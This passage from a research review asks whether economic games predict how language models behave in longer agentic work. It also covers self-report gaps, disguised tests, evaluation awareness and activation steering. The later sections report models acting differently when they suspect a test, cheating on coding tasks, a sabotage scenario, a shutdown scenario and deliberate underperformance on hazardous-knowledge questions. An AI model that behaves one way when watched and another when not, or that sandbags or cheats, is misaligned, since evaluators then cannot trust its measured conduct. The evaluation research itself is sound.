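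Differences in how well models understand the rules may partly explain the link between game results and performance in fuller tasks. Several small models chose numbers near the maximum in every game. They put in 9.9 to 10 units of effort, took 9.5 to 10 tokens from the shared resource and contributed 8.7 to 9.8 tokens per round in the collective risk game, where 1 from each player would have been enough. Choosing high numbers counts as cooperation in the first game, greed in the second and waste in the third. Kumar and colleagues note that these models fail to tell the games apart. Such a model may also write poor reports, and controls for size and benchmark results may not remove the whole effect.

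In the team production game, which gave the most consistent result, models that drew more units did worse on all three outcomes. Players invest in this game by drawing units and pay for each one, so the result doesn't fit the study's abstract, which describes the better models as the ones that invest in team production instead of playing greedily. If everyone draws 5, each team produces 1,000 × 0.75 × 0.5⁵ ≈ 23, which is less than the 50 it needs. If everyone draws 6, each team produces 1,000 × 0.7 × 0.6⁵ ≈ 54, and every player earns 20 − 6 = 14. If everyone draws 10, the teams also succeed, but each player earns only 10. Drawing too much is therefore wasteful and lowers the player's own earnings. The result may mean that models that use more than a job requires in the game also do so in longer work, which would be useful to know but isn't a finding about selfishness.

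The margins of error are probably too narrow as well. The analysis uses 3,473 combinations of model and working conditions, but each of the 41 models has only one score per game. The equation for the outcomes has no term for lasting differences between models that the controls miss. If such differences make up a tenth of the unexplained variation, then with about 85 observations per model, the margins should be about three times as wide (√(1 + 84 × 0.1) ≈ 3.1). The weakest-link effect on accuracy would be 1.9 ± 3.4 instead of 1.9 ± 1.1, so it could easily be due to chance. The team production results would still exceed their margins of error.

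The whole regression, including the tasks and the benchmark scores, accounts for about 30 per cent of the variation in accuracy, 53 per cent in quality and 29 per cent in completeness. These figures measure its fit to the models the researchers used to build it, and new models would be harder to predict. In the main analysis, the scientific results also influence the estimates of each model's game disposition. When the researchers estimated the dispositions from the games alone, as a forecaster would have to, the share for quality fell to about 41 per cent. Most of the coefficients kept the same sign.

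They also tried to change cooperation directly by prompting the models to think about what the other players were thinking. In the games, this closed about 3.5 per cent of the gap between selfish play and the best joint outcome. In the reports, it raised completeness by 2.3 points but didn't improve accuracy or quality. This is weak evidence against a link between the games and the reports, because such a small effect in the games might not show up in the reports even if the link were real.

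Scoring errors can also create a correlation between game results and task results. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) corrects the first release of its own benchmark after a check against the raw answers. The program had recorded a default value as the model's choice when it couldn't read an answer, and one striking result about framing came entirely from a zero that the analysis had inserted. Such errors are especially likely with models that reason at length, because they can reach their output limit before they answer. If a program recorded every missing answer as a contribution of zero, a model that often reached its limit would look selfish in the game and would also fail to finish long tasks. Measured selfishness would then predict poor work even if the model weren't selfish. Kumar and colleagues reduce this risk by controlling for models' scores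 on an instruction-following benchmark.

The study is still good evidence that short games can help predict results in long tasks, at least for small and medium-sized open models. It doesn't test whether games predict how models rank on a disposition or how strongly they show it, because it didn't measure how much the teams shared, conceded or kept for themselves.

### What models say about themselves

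Researchers have compared models' behaviour with their questionnaire answers more often than with their play in games. A questionnaire asks a model to describe its own tendencies, and the answers predict its behaviour poorly even when they are very consistent.

Most earlier researchers used personality tests written for people, so a mismatch between a model's answers and its behavior could have meant only that human traits don't describe language models. To avoid this problem, Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, wrote 300 items about things models do, such as adding disclaimers or refusing harmless requests, and had 25 models answer each item 30 times. The answers grouped into five traits, and each model's scores barely changed between runs, with correlations of at least 0.965.

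He then collected 2,500 replies to ordinary user requests that invited the behaviour without requiring it. A group of 151 people rated a sample of 300 replies.

| Trait | Correlation between self-report and people's ratings |
|---|---|
| Responsiveness (adapts to the user and engages) | 0.18 |
| Deference (stays within the request) | −0.10 |
| Guardedness (cautious, refuses doubtful requests) | −0.14 |
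| Boldness (original and opinionated) | 0.10 |
| Verbosity (adds disclaimers, preambles and offers) | 0.40 |

The average correlation across the five traits is 0.09. With only 25 models, the correlation for any single trait is imprecise, and even the 0.40 for verbosity could be due to chance. But the confidence interval for the average has an upper limit of 0.18, so a moderate overall link is unlikely. Careless raters don't explain Contreras's results either. On guardedness, people's ratings were reliable enough to allow a correlation of up to about 0.78. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, but people rated it slightly more guarded than average.

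Contreras also tested the same tendencies in two ways, with direct statements and with short scenarios that had four possible responses. The models' rankings in the two formats were unrelated, with an average correlation of −0.07. Researchers therefore can't assume that a described situation is just a more realistic measure of what a direct statement measures. This also matters for games, because most of them are short described situations.

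Another of his findings affects how much to trust studies like the one on scientific teams. He had three AI models judge all the replies, and self-reported responsiveness correlated at 0.53 with their ratings, compared with 0.18 for people's ratings. A study that used only AI judges would therefore have found the questionnaire fairly valid. The difference is significant only on a single uncorrected test, so this finding is tentative. Kumar and colleagues compared their judge with a second AI model and found correlations of 0.59 for accuracy and more than 0.8 for the other two outcomes, but two AI judges can agree because they share a bias. Accuracy is probably the outcome least affected by such a bias, despite the lower agreement, because the judge had a list of correct findings to look for.

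In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) compared models' self-reports with their advice. They reworded statements from established questionnaires on empathy, emotion regulation, assertiveness and impulsiveness to describe what a model recommends. From these they made 2,262 situational judgement tests, short stories with two possible courses of action. In one, a user has five minutes to buy a cheap trip to Iceland and hasn't checked their savings or work schedule. All ten people who judged this story preferred to wait, but Grok 4 recommended booking the trip.

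The 25 models answered in their own words, and another model recorded which action each answer recommended. Taubenfeld and colleagues compared this advice with the self-reports only on stories where people disagreed, since a model might drop its usual tendency when one answer is plainly right. All 25 models rated themselves below the midpoint of the impulsiveness scale, but most of them recommended the impulsive action more than half the time.

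That comparison of levels is weaker than it looks, because there is no reason to equate the middle of a seven-point scale with choosing the impulsive action in half of a particular set of stories. A set with milder risks would give a higher rate. Comparing how the models rank avoids this problem, and their self-reports often failed to predict which of them would give the more impulsive, empathetic or assertive advice.

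The models may also have differed too little to rank meaningfully. Even where people were evenly divided, ten models from different families agreed with one another at least 83 per cent of the time on average. When most models recommend the same thing, incidental details of wording can determine how they rank. Economic games can have the same problem. Many models split the money equally in the dictator game, which leaves few differences to compare with their behaviour elsewhere.

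### Priorities in the abstract and in a dilemma

A model can also state its priorities by saying which of two values, such as truthfulness and privacy, matters more. Economists call such answers stated preferences, and call preferences inferred from a person's choices revealed preferences. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) compared the two in 24 models. They ranked 16 values for each model, first from its stated preferences and then from its choices in 3,000 dilemmas. The correlation between the two rankings depended heavily on whether the model could decline to choose.

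| Abstract question | Dilemma | Correlation between the rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Must choose | Must choose | Varied widely between models |
| May answer "equal" or "depends" | Must choose | Higher for most models |
| May answer "equal" or "depends" | May answer "equal" or "depends" | Near zero or negative for many models |

For Llama 3.1 405B, the correlation between the model's stated preferences and its later choices rose from about 0.2 in the first arrangement to about 0.7 in the second. In the second arrangement, Mahajan and colleagues dropped the neutral answers before ranking the values, which left only the comparisons where the model stated a preference.

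The low correlations in the third arrangement have a different cause. Models gave neutral answers to between 48 and 100 per cent of the abstract questions, and some also gave neutral answers in nearly all the dilemmas. Sixteen values form 120 pairs. If a model answers each pair once and is neutral on 95 per cent of them, only six non-neutral answers remain, which is too few to rank 16 values. A correlation near zero then gives little evidence about whether the model's behaviour contradicts its stated values.

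These correlations compare the order of values within one model. They don't show whether the model that cares most about truthfulness in the abstract also acts most truthfully, which is what rank prediction would mean for games. But the problem with forced answers does apply to games. A canonical game requires a number, so it records a choice even when the model has no settled tendency, and the number may depend on small details of the prompt. A deployed agent can ask its client what to do or put off the decision. If it does this often, the forced choice in the game describes something that seldom happens in deployment.

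Mahajan and colleagues also tried to make models act more consistently with their stated values by putting each model's own ranking into its system prompt before the dilemmas. A few models became more consistent, but many, including the Claude models, became less so. If a company lists 16 priorities in a system prompt, the model may not follow their order.

### One dilemma in six thousand stories

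Researchers can also compare games with fuller situations by keeping the payoffs and changing the story around them. In *Framing the Game*, Robinson and Burden (2025) had Llama 3.3 70B write stories around a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. The stories covered ten topics, took place in the real world or an imaginary one, and made the two sides allies, enemies or neutral. There were 100 stories for each combination, or 6,000 in total. Three models, all from 2024, answered each story twice, with the order of the two options switched. The table shows how often they cooperated.

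| Topic | Llama 3.3 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global politics, 21st century | 75% | 74% | 70% |
| Politics | 63% | 64% | 71% |
| Business | 54% | 63% | 67% |
| US politics in 2020 | 49% | 56% | 55% |
| Global politics, 20th century | 48% | 57% | 59% |
| International business | 47% | 58% | 53% |
| Social events | 45% | 48% | 66% |
| Global politics, 5th century | 41% | 50% | 58% |
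| US business | 30% | 38% | 43% |
| Sport | 26% | 44% | 50% |

A model's cooperation rate on one topic would be a bad forecast of its rate on another. Llama's rate ranges from 26 to 75 per cent, and even "business" and "US business" differ by 24 points. The ranking of the models is more consistent across topics. GPT-4o cooperated most in seven of the ten topics and Llama cooperated least in nine, although some of the differences are within the margin of error of about 4 points. If this pattern held for more models, a game would be more useful for choosing between models than for predicting how often the chosen model will cooperate.

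Across all the stories, whether the world was real or imaginary made almost no difference to cooperation, because opposite effects in different topics cancelled out. In stories about allies in 5th-century politics, for example, GPT-4o cooperated 98 per cent of the time when the world was real and 37 per cent when it was imaginary.

Much of the variation was predictable. Robinson and Burden trained a simple program to guess each choice from the topic, the world, the relationship and the order of the options, and it was right 70 to 74 per cent of the time. Some of the patterns it learned came only from the format, since swapping the order of the options reversed 15 per cent of Llama's and Claude's choices and 21 per cent of GPT-4o's. Choices varied just as much when a model remarked that the story was a prisoner's dilemma, so recognising the game didn't lead these models to one standard answer.

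The stories may not all have the same payoffs, though, because the model that wrote them was told not to state the payoffs. In one published example, the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank each choose between strict and flexible terms for loans to developing countries. Strict terms are the cooperative choice in this story, since both institutions do moderately well if both are strict and face serious difficulties if both are flexible. A model that chose flexible terms to help the borrowers would count as a defector. In stories like this, a change in the cooperation rate may reflect which policy the model favors rather than how it treats its partner.

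An older experiment, *Strategic behavior of large language models and the role of game structure* (Lorè and Heydari, 2024), varied the payoffs as well as the story. It combined four games with five settings, including a business meeting, talks about the environment and a chat between friends, and ran each combination 300 times with GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2. GPT-3.5 responded more to the setting than to the game, and often defected even when cooperation had the higher payoff whatever the other player did. GPT-4 responded mainly to the game and nearly always made the same choice within each game. Llama 2 responded to both.

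These results are not a sound basis for forecasting a current model's behaviour. They do suggest that models can differ in how much a story changes their choices, as well as in how much they cooperate. If so, no single correction for moving from a game to a business setting will suit every model. A model like GPT-4 would need little correction, while a score for a model like GPT-3.5 would mostly reflect the setting of the test.

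### Is a game choice closer to behaviour than a self-report?

Games are clearly better evidence than questionnaires in one respect. When a model answers a questionnaire, it describes itself, and it can learn to do so flatteringly without acting on the description. In a game, the model makes a decision that determines what two players receive under stated rules, so a researcher can change the rules and see whether the decision changes sensibly. No such test exists for a statement like "I tend to be fair".

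| | Questionnaire | Economic game | Task at work |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the model produces | A rating of itself | One choice or a short series | Many messages and actions |
| What depends on the answer | Nothing | Points or money within the prompt | Real or simulated results for other people |
| Whose interests the model usually serves | Nobody's | Its own, as a player | A client's |
| What else affects the result | Wording | Wording and grasp of the rules | Skill, tools, memory and what others do |

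But a game choice is still a short written answer about an imaginary situation, and in that respect it resembles one of Taubenfeld and colleagues' situational judgement tests. Preferences don't always carry over even from separate questions to a game. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) estimates each model's preferences from its answers to elicitation questions, then uses them to predict the outcome of the last round of several games. The test uses the last round because there are no later rounds to plan for, so planning ahead can't explain a mismatch. The predictions were most consistently wrong about the player's own earnings. Errors about the partner's earnings and an environmental outcome varied by game and model.

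The last row of the comparison may be the most important for deployment. In a dictator game, the amount a model gives is almost entirely its choice, because nothing can go wrong between deciding to give $30 and giving it. In a long task, the result also depends on the model's ability. If a buyer would pay up to $100 for a part and the seller would accept as little as $60, any price in between benefits both, and $80 divides the $40 gain equally. A buyer's agent that pays $90 has given the seller three quarters of the gain. It may have wanted to be generous, but it may also have misjudged the seller's limit, revealed its own limit or given up too early, and a dictator game can't detect those mistakes.

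A game score could therefore measure generosity perfectly and still fail to predict prices if models differ more in bargaining skill than in generosity. Games could also predict performance for reasons unrelated to what they are supposed to measure. In Kumar and colleagues' study, a general ability to follow rules may have produced some of the link between games and reports.

### When the model acts for a client

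A trading agent takes instructions from the person or company it works for, usually called the principal. A dictator or ultimatum game has no principal unless the researcher adds one, and adding one can greatly change how a model plays. In Araujo and Uhlig's experiment, Llama 3.3 offered far less when it advised a person than when it played for itself. Albayaydh and Zhao report a similar pattern for responders, the players who receive the offers. In several studies, models rejected low offers in the ultimatum game, as people do, unless the prompt told them to act purely as rational maximisers.

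A simple calculation shows what instructions could do to a prediction. Suppose that a model would concede d dollars out of every 100 if left to itself, that its client wants it to concede t dollars, and that it gives the client's wish a weight of w between 0 and 1. Then

concession = (1 − w) × d + w × t

In an invented example, a client wants two models to concede nothing, so t is 0. Without instructions, Model A would concede $50 and Model B $20. If both give the instruction a weight of 0.9, A concedes $5 and B concedes $2. The game still ranks them correctly, but the difference between them has shrunk from $30 to $3, and ordinary variation between deals could easily hide it. If A gives the instruction a weight of 0.9 and B only 0.5, A concedes $5 and B concedes $10, so the model that was more generous in the game becomes the tougher negotiator. In that case the client needs to know how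 closely each model follows instructions, which a game that the model plays for itself doesn't measure.

Most clients don't say exactly how much to concede, and how much the model decides for itself probably depends on the wording. "Get a good price but keep the supplier happy" leaves more room for the model's own tendencies than "pay as little as you can". Game scores should therefore be more useful when instructions are vague. They should also be more useful when a model divides something between people who are not its clients, such as places on a course or time on a shared machine, because the instruction may not favour anyone.

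People may also judge the same choice differently depending on the model's role. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* proposes testing whether people object more to a model that decides a split alone, like the dictator in the dictator game, than to one that only accepts or rejects what others propose, like the responder in the ultimatum game. If they do, a model's score in one role would poorly predict whether users will accept its conduct in the other.

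Instructions matter most when the client wants something dishonest. Affonso, citing an earlier study, writes that dishonest behaviour increases when people delegate to AI agents. One possible reason is that people ask agents to do things they would be ashamed to do themselves. Another is that an agent may carry out a request that a human employee would refuse. Neither depends on how much the model would share with a stranger, so a model that always divides $100 equally might still falsely tell a buyer that a rival has offered more if its client asks it to.

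The dictator and ultimatum games can't test a model's honesty, because both players know the amount and have nothing to lie about. In trade, the seller usually knows more than the buyer about the quality of the goods, as the sports-card dealers did in List's experiment, and each side has a price limit that the other doesn't know. A researcher could give a model goods of known quality to sell to a buyer who can't inspect them, then compare what the model says and delivers when its client presses it to sell and when the client doesn't. This would be better evidence of a sales agent's honesty than any dictator score, though the model might still treat the sale as a simulation.

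## Can the causes be separated by changing the prompt?

Changing the prompt can partly separate the causes. A researcher can hold a game's payoffs fixed, systematically vary the wording around them, and see which changes affect how much a model gives. The results can be strong evidence against memory, suspicion or a habit tied to game-like prompts as the cause, but they are weaker evidence for any one of these, because a story that hides a test also changes what a generous choice means.

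### Crossing the form of the game with a test cue

The basic design has four versions of a dictator game. Two use the canonical form, in which the model divides $100 with "another player". The other two are disguised games, with the same choices and payoffs but a different story and labels. For example, the organisers of a street market might have $100 left over and let one stallholder divide it with the stallholder opposite, who has no say. One version of each form also includes an explicit test cue, such as "This is a test of how AI models make decisions." The cue shouldn't mention fairness or strategy, since a model may react differently to different kinds of test.

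The table shows invented averages.

| | With the cue | Without the cue | Effect of the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canonical game | $50 | $46 | $4 |
| Disguised game | $40 | $28 | $12 |
| **Effect of the canonical form** | **$10** | **$18** | |

The interaction is the difference between the two effects of the cue, 4 − 12 = −8. The two effects of form differ by the same amount, 10 − 18 = −8. A researcher who tried the cue only in the canonical game would see the amount given increase by $4 and might conclude that suspicion has little effect.

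The cue raises giving only a little in the canonical game because that game already looks like a test. Suppose the model gives $55 on average when it suspects a test and $25 when it doesn't. Without the cue, it suspects a test in 70 per cent of canonical games and 10 per cent of disguised ones. Adding the cue makes it suspicious in four ninths of the runs where it otherwise wouldn't be. Those runs make up 30 per cent of canonical games, so suspicion rises by about 13 percentage points and average giving rises by $4 (0.133 × $30). They make up 90 per cent of disguised games, so suspicion rises by 40 points and giving by $12 (0.4 × $30).

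These rates reproduce all four averages, but a different cause could produce the same interaction. If the model never gave more than half, it would have little room to go above $46 whatever the prompt said. Any gift above $50 among the individual answers would rule out such a limit.

The interaction is also harder to measure than the separate effects. If single answers have a standard deviation of $20 and each version runs 100 times, the standard error is about $2.80 for the effect of the cue within one form and $4 for the interaction, so an interaction of −$8 would be just significant. Each of the four versions also needs several wordings, with incidental details varied in the same way in each. Bin Tareaf found that reversing the order of the two actions in a prisoner's dilemma lowered one model's cooperation by 58 percentage points. The amount should stay at $100 because Huynh and colleagues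 found that models change their choices when the same game appears in different units.

Even precise results would not explain why the canonical form raises giving by $18, which could be due to recall, habit or suspicion. The cue's effect is also ambiguous. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes a fragile model, whose answers happen to change with test-like wording, from one that adapts its behaviour to tests in order to meet different objectives in different settings. Either could give $12 more when it reads the cue, and we can't tell them apart by their behaviour within the test.

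### Removing one feature at a time

In the closest published experiment on an economic game, Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026, *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*) had four models play 50-round prisoner's dilemmas against copies of themselves, and removed features in sequence. The table shows how often the first player cooperated. Each row keeps the changes made in the rows above it.

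| Version | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 70B | Qwen2.5 32B | Qwen2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named game | 2% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Without a statement of the equilibrium | 3% | 100% | 100% | 91% |
| Without the name | 51% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| With every payoff doubled, plus 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 89% |
| With "Circle" and "Square" as labels | 72% | 52% | 36% | 47% |

For the three larger models, removing the name of the game made almost no difference, but replacing "Cooperate" and "Defect" with neutral labels cut cooperation by roughly half or more. Deleting the name but keeping those labels therefore hardly disguises the game. The smallest model, by contrast, cooperated far more once the name was removed.

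The experiment can't show why the labels matter. A model might choose "Cooperate" because the label is well known from published experiments or because it is a word of approval. Rates near 50 per cent under the neutral labels could also mean the models were choosing almost at random. In six other dilemmas with random payoffs and the same neutral labels, the three larger models cooperated between 0 and 39 per cent of the time.

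Because the features were removed in a fixed order, the results also don't show whether the name would matter in a game with neutral labels. Testing every combination of name and labels, as in the four-version design, would answer that.

### Versions that test for other causes

To test for recall, a researcher can change the payoffs so that the remembered answer no longer makes sense, as SILICA does in the ultimatum game. Similarly, a researcher could change a dictator game so that the other player receives only 10 cents of each dollar given.

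Under Fehr and Schmidt's utility function, each dollar given up now narrows the gap between the players by $1.10. Giving raises a player's utility only if β, the dislike of being ahead, is above 1/1.1, or about 0.91. A player with a higher β gives until the shares are equal, at about $91, and a player with a lower β gives nothing. A gift of $50 is optimal only for a player with a β of exactly 1/1.1, who is indifferent between all gifts up to about $91. A model that still gives $50 is probably repeating a remembered answer or following a habit of choosing half.

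Running the new payoffs in both forms helps separate these two explanations. A general habit of choosing half should persist in the disguised game, while recall should have less effect if the model no longer recognises the experiment.

De Quidt, Haushofer and Roth's bounding method can measure a different influence, the tendency to do what the researcher seems to expect. Suppose the model gives $34 in the disguised game when told that the researcher expects it to give more, and $24 when told that the researcher expects it to give less. Under the method's assumptions, the amount it would give without this influence lies between $24 and $34.

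A narrow gap like this one would be informative, but a wide gap would be hard to interpret because the model may treat the statement as an instruction. *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* uses a related pair of dictator-game prompts that differ in one word, calling the model either a "generous" or a "selfish" decision maker. Those words assign the model a character, so comparing the two prompts can't measure how it responds to a researcher's expectations.

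An embedded game tests whether the short format matters by placing the same payoffs inside a longer task that isn't presented as a game. For example, a model could handle an order for a client over twenty emails. Near the end, a shared delivery saves $100, and the model has to divide the saving between the client and the supplier, who has no say in the split. The emails contain no payoff table and don't ask for a single integer.

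The emails are best compared with a short message about the same client, supplier and saving, because some models give less when they act for a client than when they play for themselves. If the model gives $28 in the short message and $15 in the emails, the difference could come from a habit tied to short, game-like prompts, from the length of the task, or from something in the earlier emails. A third version could keep all twenty emails but end with a payoff table and a request for one integer. If the model then gave $28 again, the format would be the likely cause.

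A researcher would run the versions that take less work first and the embedded game last, once the earlier results show which cues to leave out of it.

| Order | Version | Result | Counts against |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The four basic versions | The cue raises suspicion in the disguised game but doesn't change giving | An effect of suspicion |
| 2 | Changed payoffs in both forms | Giving follows the new payoffs equally well in both | Recall |
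| 3 | Expected answer stated in each direction | Giving hardly changes | A wish to meet expectations |
| 4 | Embedded game | The model gives as much as in the matching short message | A habit tied to the format |
| 5 | Several different embedded games | Models that give more in one task don't give more in the others | A general disposition to share |

If a model gives the same amount in all four basic versions, a researcher could go straight to the embedded games. Memory and suspicion would be less likely to explain the score, but the model could still be choosing half out of habit whenever a short prompt mentions sharing.

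### Checking that a disguise worked

All of this depends on disguises that keep the payoffs clear but hide the fact that the prompt is a test. Researchers can check both using separate copies of the model, which leaves the original choice unaffected. They could ask one copy how much each stallholder ends up with if the first passes on $30, and another whether the situation resembles a known experiment. A third could judge whether the message came from a test, and do the same for real requests to divide money as a comparison.

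The wording of the question also affects how well a model appears to detect tests. Li and colleagues found that a fixed set of questions could understate a model's ability by up to 0.08 in AUROC, compared with questions chosen for that model. Some of their questions never mention evaluation, such as one that asks whether a slightly wrong answer would be likely to harm anyone in the real world.

A trained classifier is another option, but it may detect a prompt's layout instead of its purpose. Devbunova (2026) varied the two independently in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, using a design much like the four-version game. The prompts came from tests or real users, and appeared either in a rigid exam format or as casual messages. She then trained probes on the activations of Llama 3.1 8B.

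| Share of prompts that the probe labelled as tests | Usual training | Training on all four kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Tests in exam format | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Tests as casual messages | 0% | 100% |
| Real requests as casual messages | 0% | 0% |
| Real requests in exam format | 94.5% | 7.2% |

A probe trained the usual way, on exam questions and real chats, detected little except the format. Training on all four kinds of prompt largely solved that problem, but the new probe may have learned to recognise the datasets the prompts came from. It labelled none of 920 prompts from two well-known safety tests as tests. A researcher who used it to check a disguised game could therefore wrongly conclude that the disguise had worked.

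Hiding a game from larger models may also require different changes to the prompt. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) argues that larger models rely less on format and more on context to recognize evaluations. If so, removing the payoff table might hide a game from a small model, but a large one might still notice that nobody would plausibly ask the question.

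### Comparing a test with real use

The most direct check of realism is to show a judge a test transcript next to a real one and ask which is the test. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) did this for simulated coding work at the UK's AI Security Institute. The researchers summarised the tasks in institute staff's real sessions with Claude Code, a coding assistant, and ran the same tasks in a simulation. The best model identified the simulated session in only 62 per cent of pairs, and most did worse than chance. But when the simulated task offered a chance to sabotage safety research, the models could distinguish it from real use.

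The simulation was therefore convincing, but some of the tasks were not. A researcher could separate these two sources of suspicion in an embedded game by running the twenty emails with and without the $100 decision. If only the version with the decision looked like a test, making the emails more realistic wouldn't help much.

Souly and colleagues built their simulation on Petri, an open-source tool in which one AI model plays both the user and the computer system for the model under test. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added measures to make its scenarios more realistic. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) then gave Petri real system prompts, tool descriptions and code. They measured how often a judge mistook the test for the real session, which would happen half the time if the two were indistinguishable. In five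 scenarios that tempted Claude Sonnet 4.5 to cheat on a programming task, this rate rose from 4.6 to 32.8 per cent with the added resources, but how often the model cheated did not change significantly.

This is some evidence that suspicion had little effect on cheating, though the judge still spotted the test about two thirds of the time. Kissane and colleagues suggest that a model might change its behaviour only when it is almost certain which situation it is in. Real materials also helped much less in a scenario about shutting the model down. The rate there was near zero with real materials alone, 15 per cent after the researchers rewrote the scenario, and 19.3 per cent with both changes.

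Measures of a test's realism can be misleading. *Measuring eval awareness* (Menon, 2026) found that judges considered a test transcript more realistic when it came second in a pair. The order changed the result by 30 to 43 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge, and by 7 to 9 with Claude Opus 4.5. When the same judges rated transcripts one at a time, every real transcript scored at least as high as every synthetic one. A researcher should therefore show each pair in both orders and use more than one measure.

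In Li and colleagues' data, 11.25 per cent of the variation in suspicion of real transcripts depended on which model had written the replies, and having another model rewrite the last few replies didn't remove the difference. It is therefore better to compare a model's disguised games with real conversations from the same model or its close relatives.

*Improving audit realism with inference time compute* (2026) uses the tested model to make the test more realistic. The model criticises each message from the simulated user, then the program rewrites the message and keeps the version the model rates most realistic. This tripled the rate at which tests passed as real for three of four models, although the rate stayed below 50 per cent. The tested model was also the final judge, so some of the gain may reflect its own preferences for certain messages, but early experiments with other judges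 also showed improvement.

Concerning behaviour rose slightly in Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 and fell slightly in GPT-5.5. The researchers suggest that the rewriting made the scenarios more gradual for the Claude models and less harmful for GPT-5.5. If they are right, the rewriting changed the situation as well as its realism, so lower suspicion alone can't explain the change in behaviour.

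### A disguise also changes what the choice means

Disguised economic games have the same problem. A market setting may make keeping money seem normal, but the two stallholders may also meet again, which is a reason to share. The new setting could lower giving from $46 to $28 even if the model never considered whether it was in a test.

Changing one detail in a prompt can change what a model assumes about details the prompt leaves out. In *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, Gui and Toubia (2025) asked GPT-4o mini whether it would buy each of 40 grocery products at different prices. People bought less as the price rose, but the model's purchases first rose and then fell. When they asked the model to fill in missing details, a higher price led it to assume that the customer had paid more last time and that competing products cost more.

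Gui and Toubia propose telling the model how the experiment varies the price. That can't work in a version meant to hide the experiment, because the explanation is itself a cue that this is a test. Adding details to the story, such as whether the stallholders will meet again, can help, but Gui and Toubia warn that a model may give too much weight to anything the prompt mentions.

Their fill-in-the-blank method is still useful for choosing disguises. A researcher could ask separate copies of the model how rich the other stallholder is, or whether the two know each other. The researcher could also measure social meaning by asking how appropriate it would be to give each amount. In the dictator game in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, average appropriateness ratings rose from −0.75 for giving nothing to 0.78 for giving 5, then fell to 0.52 for giving 6. A disguise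 that produced a very different pattern would be a poor substitute for the canonical game.

No single disguise will match the canonical game perfectly, so the best reply to the objection is to use many disguises and measure suspicion in each. Adding the cue to a story changes suspicion while the rest of the setting stays the same. In the market story, the cue raised suspicion from 10 to 50 per cent and giving by $12. At that rate, raising suspicion from 0 to 100 per cent would add 12/0.4 = $30. Suspicion was 60 points higher in the canonical game than in the disguised one, which would account for 0.6 × $30 = $18, the whole effect of form. If the difference had been only 30 points, it would account for $9, and the other $9 would have to come from recall, habit or the changed meaning.

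A researcher can use twenty stories to check whether the estimate stays near $30. If it ranges from −$10 to $60, the effect of suspicion depends on the story, and no single correction will work. Comparing stories that arouse equal suspicion also shows how much a story's meaning affects what the model gives. If two stories each raise suspicion in 10 per cent of runs, but the model gives $28 in one and $41 in the other, suspicion can't explain the $13 difference.

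The calculation doesn't require a perfect measure of suspicion. If the model's remarks reveal only half of its suspicion in every version, the estimate doubles to $60 but the measured difference between the forms halves to 30 points, so the product is still $18. Errors that differ between versions are more serious. Perrault and Wilder's results suggest that a model is more likely to mention a test when the prompt has just mentioned one. The cue would then seem to raise suspicion more than it does, which would make the estimate too low, and the researcher would attribute to the story part of an effect that came from suspicion.

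## Can the causes be separated by intervening on the model?

Disguising a game to look less like a test also changes the game's story. Steering avoids this problem because it can make a model more or less suspicious that it is being tested without changing the prompt. In published safety tests, steering suspicion made some models behave better and others worse. Nobody appears to have steered suspicion while a model played an economic game.

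### Building and adding the direction

The researcher starts with pairs of prompts that differ only in whether the model is in a test or in deployment, such as the 16 pairs that Heidari and colleagues used for their probes. The model processes text in successive steps called layers, and the researcher records its activations at one layer for each prompt. The researcher then subtracts the deployment activations from the test activations, averages the differences over the pairs to get a direction, and scales that direction to a length of 1.

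Steering then changes the activations at that layer while the model plays:

new activation = old activation + strength × typical length × direction

The typical length is the average length of the activations at that layer. Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but this invented example uses two. If the test prompts average (5, 2) and the deployment prompts average (2, 6), the test average minus the deployment average is (3, −4). Its length is 5, so the direction is (0.6, −0.8). With a typical length of 6 and a strength of 0.5, the program adds (1.8, −2.4). An activation at the deployment average, (2, 6), becomes (3.8, 3.6), which is 60 per cent of the way to the test average.

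A negative strength pushes the activations towards deployment instead. The program can make the change while the model reads the game, while it writes its answer, or both.

### Checking that steering did what it should

Any large enough change to a model's activations may alter its behaviour, so researchers compare the direction they are testing, such as one for suspicion, with random directions of equal size. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) steered a model as it wrote. A single random direction lowered the measured outcome by 6.6 percentage points at one strength and 7.8 at a higher one, though the intended direction had much larger effects. One random direction isn't enough to show whether the tested direction's effect is unusual. With 19, a suspicion direction no different from the random ones would have the largest effect of the 20 only one time in 20.

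*How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) also uses label-shuffled controls, in which the researcher builds a direction as usual but assigns the labels at random. For suspicion, this would mean choosing at random which prompt in each pair counts as the test. If the shuffled directions work as well as the real one, the difference between tests and deployment can't be why the real one works.

Steering can also damage a model. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) proposes tests for side effects on language quality, general ability and safety. An early experiment in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) shows why such tests matter. The researchers gave Llama 3.3 70B 1,000 multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge. It answered 58.6 per cent correctly under ordinary instructions and 15.6 per cent when instructed to underperform.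 They then tried to restore its accuracy. The last column converts their results into approximate accuracy.

| Change | Share of lost accuracy recovered | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Direction built from paired prompts | Under 5% | Under 18% |
| Best feature related to tests or deception | 25% | 26% |
| Feature for Japanese emoticons | 22% | 25% |
| Text about deployment added to the prompt | 83% | 51% |

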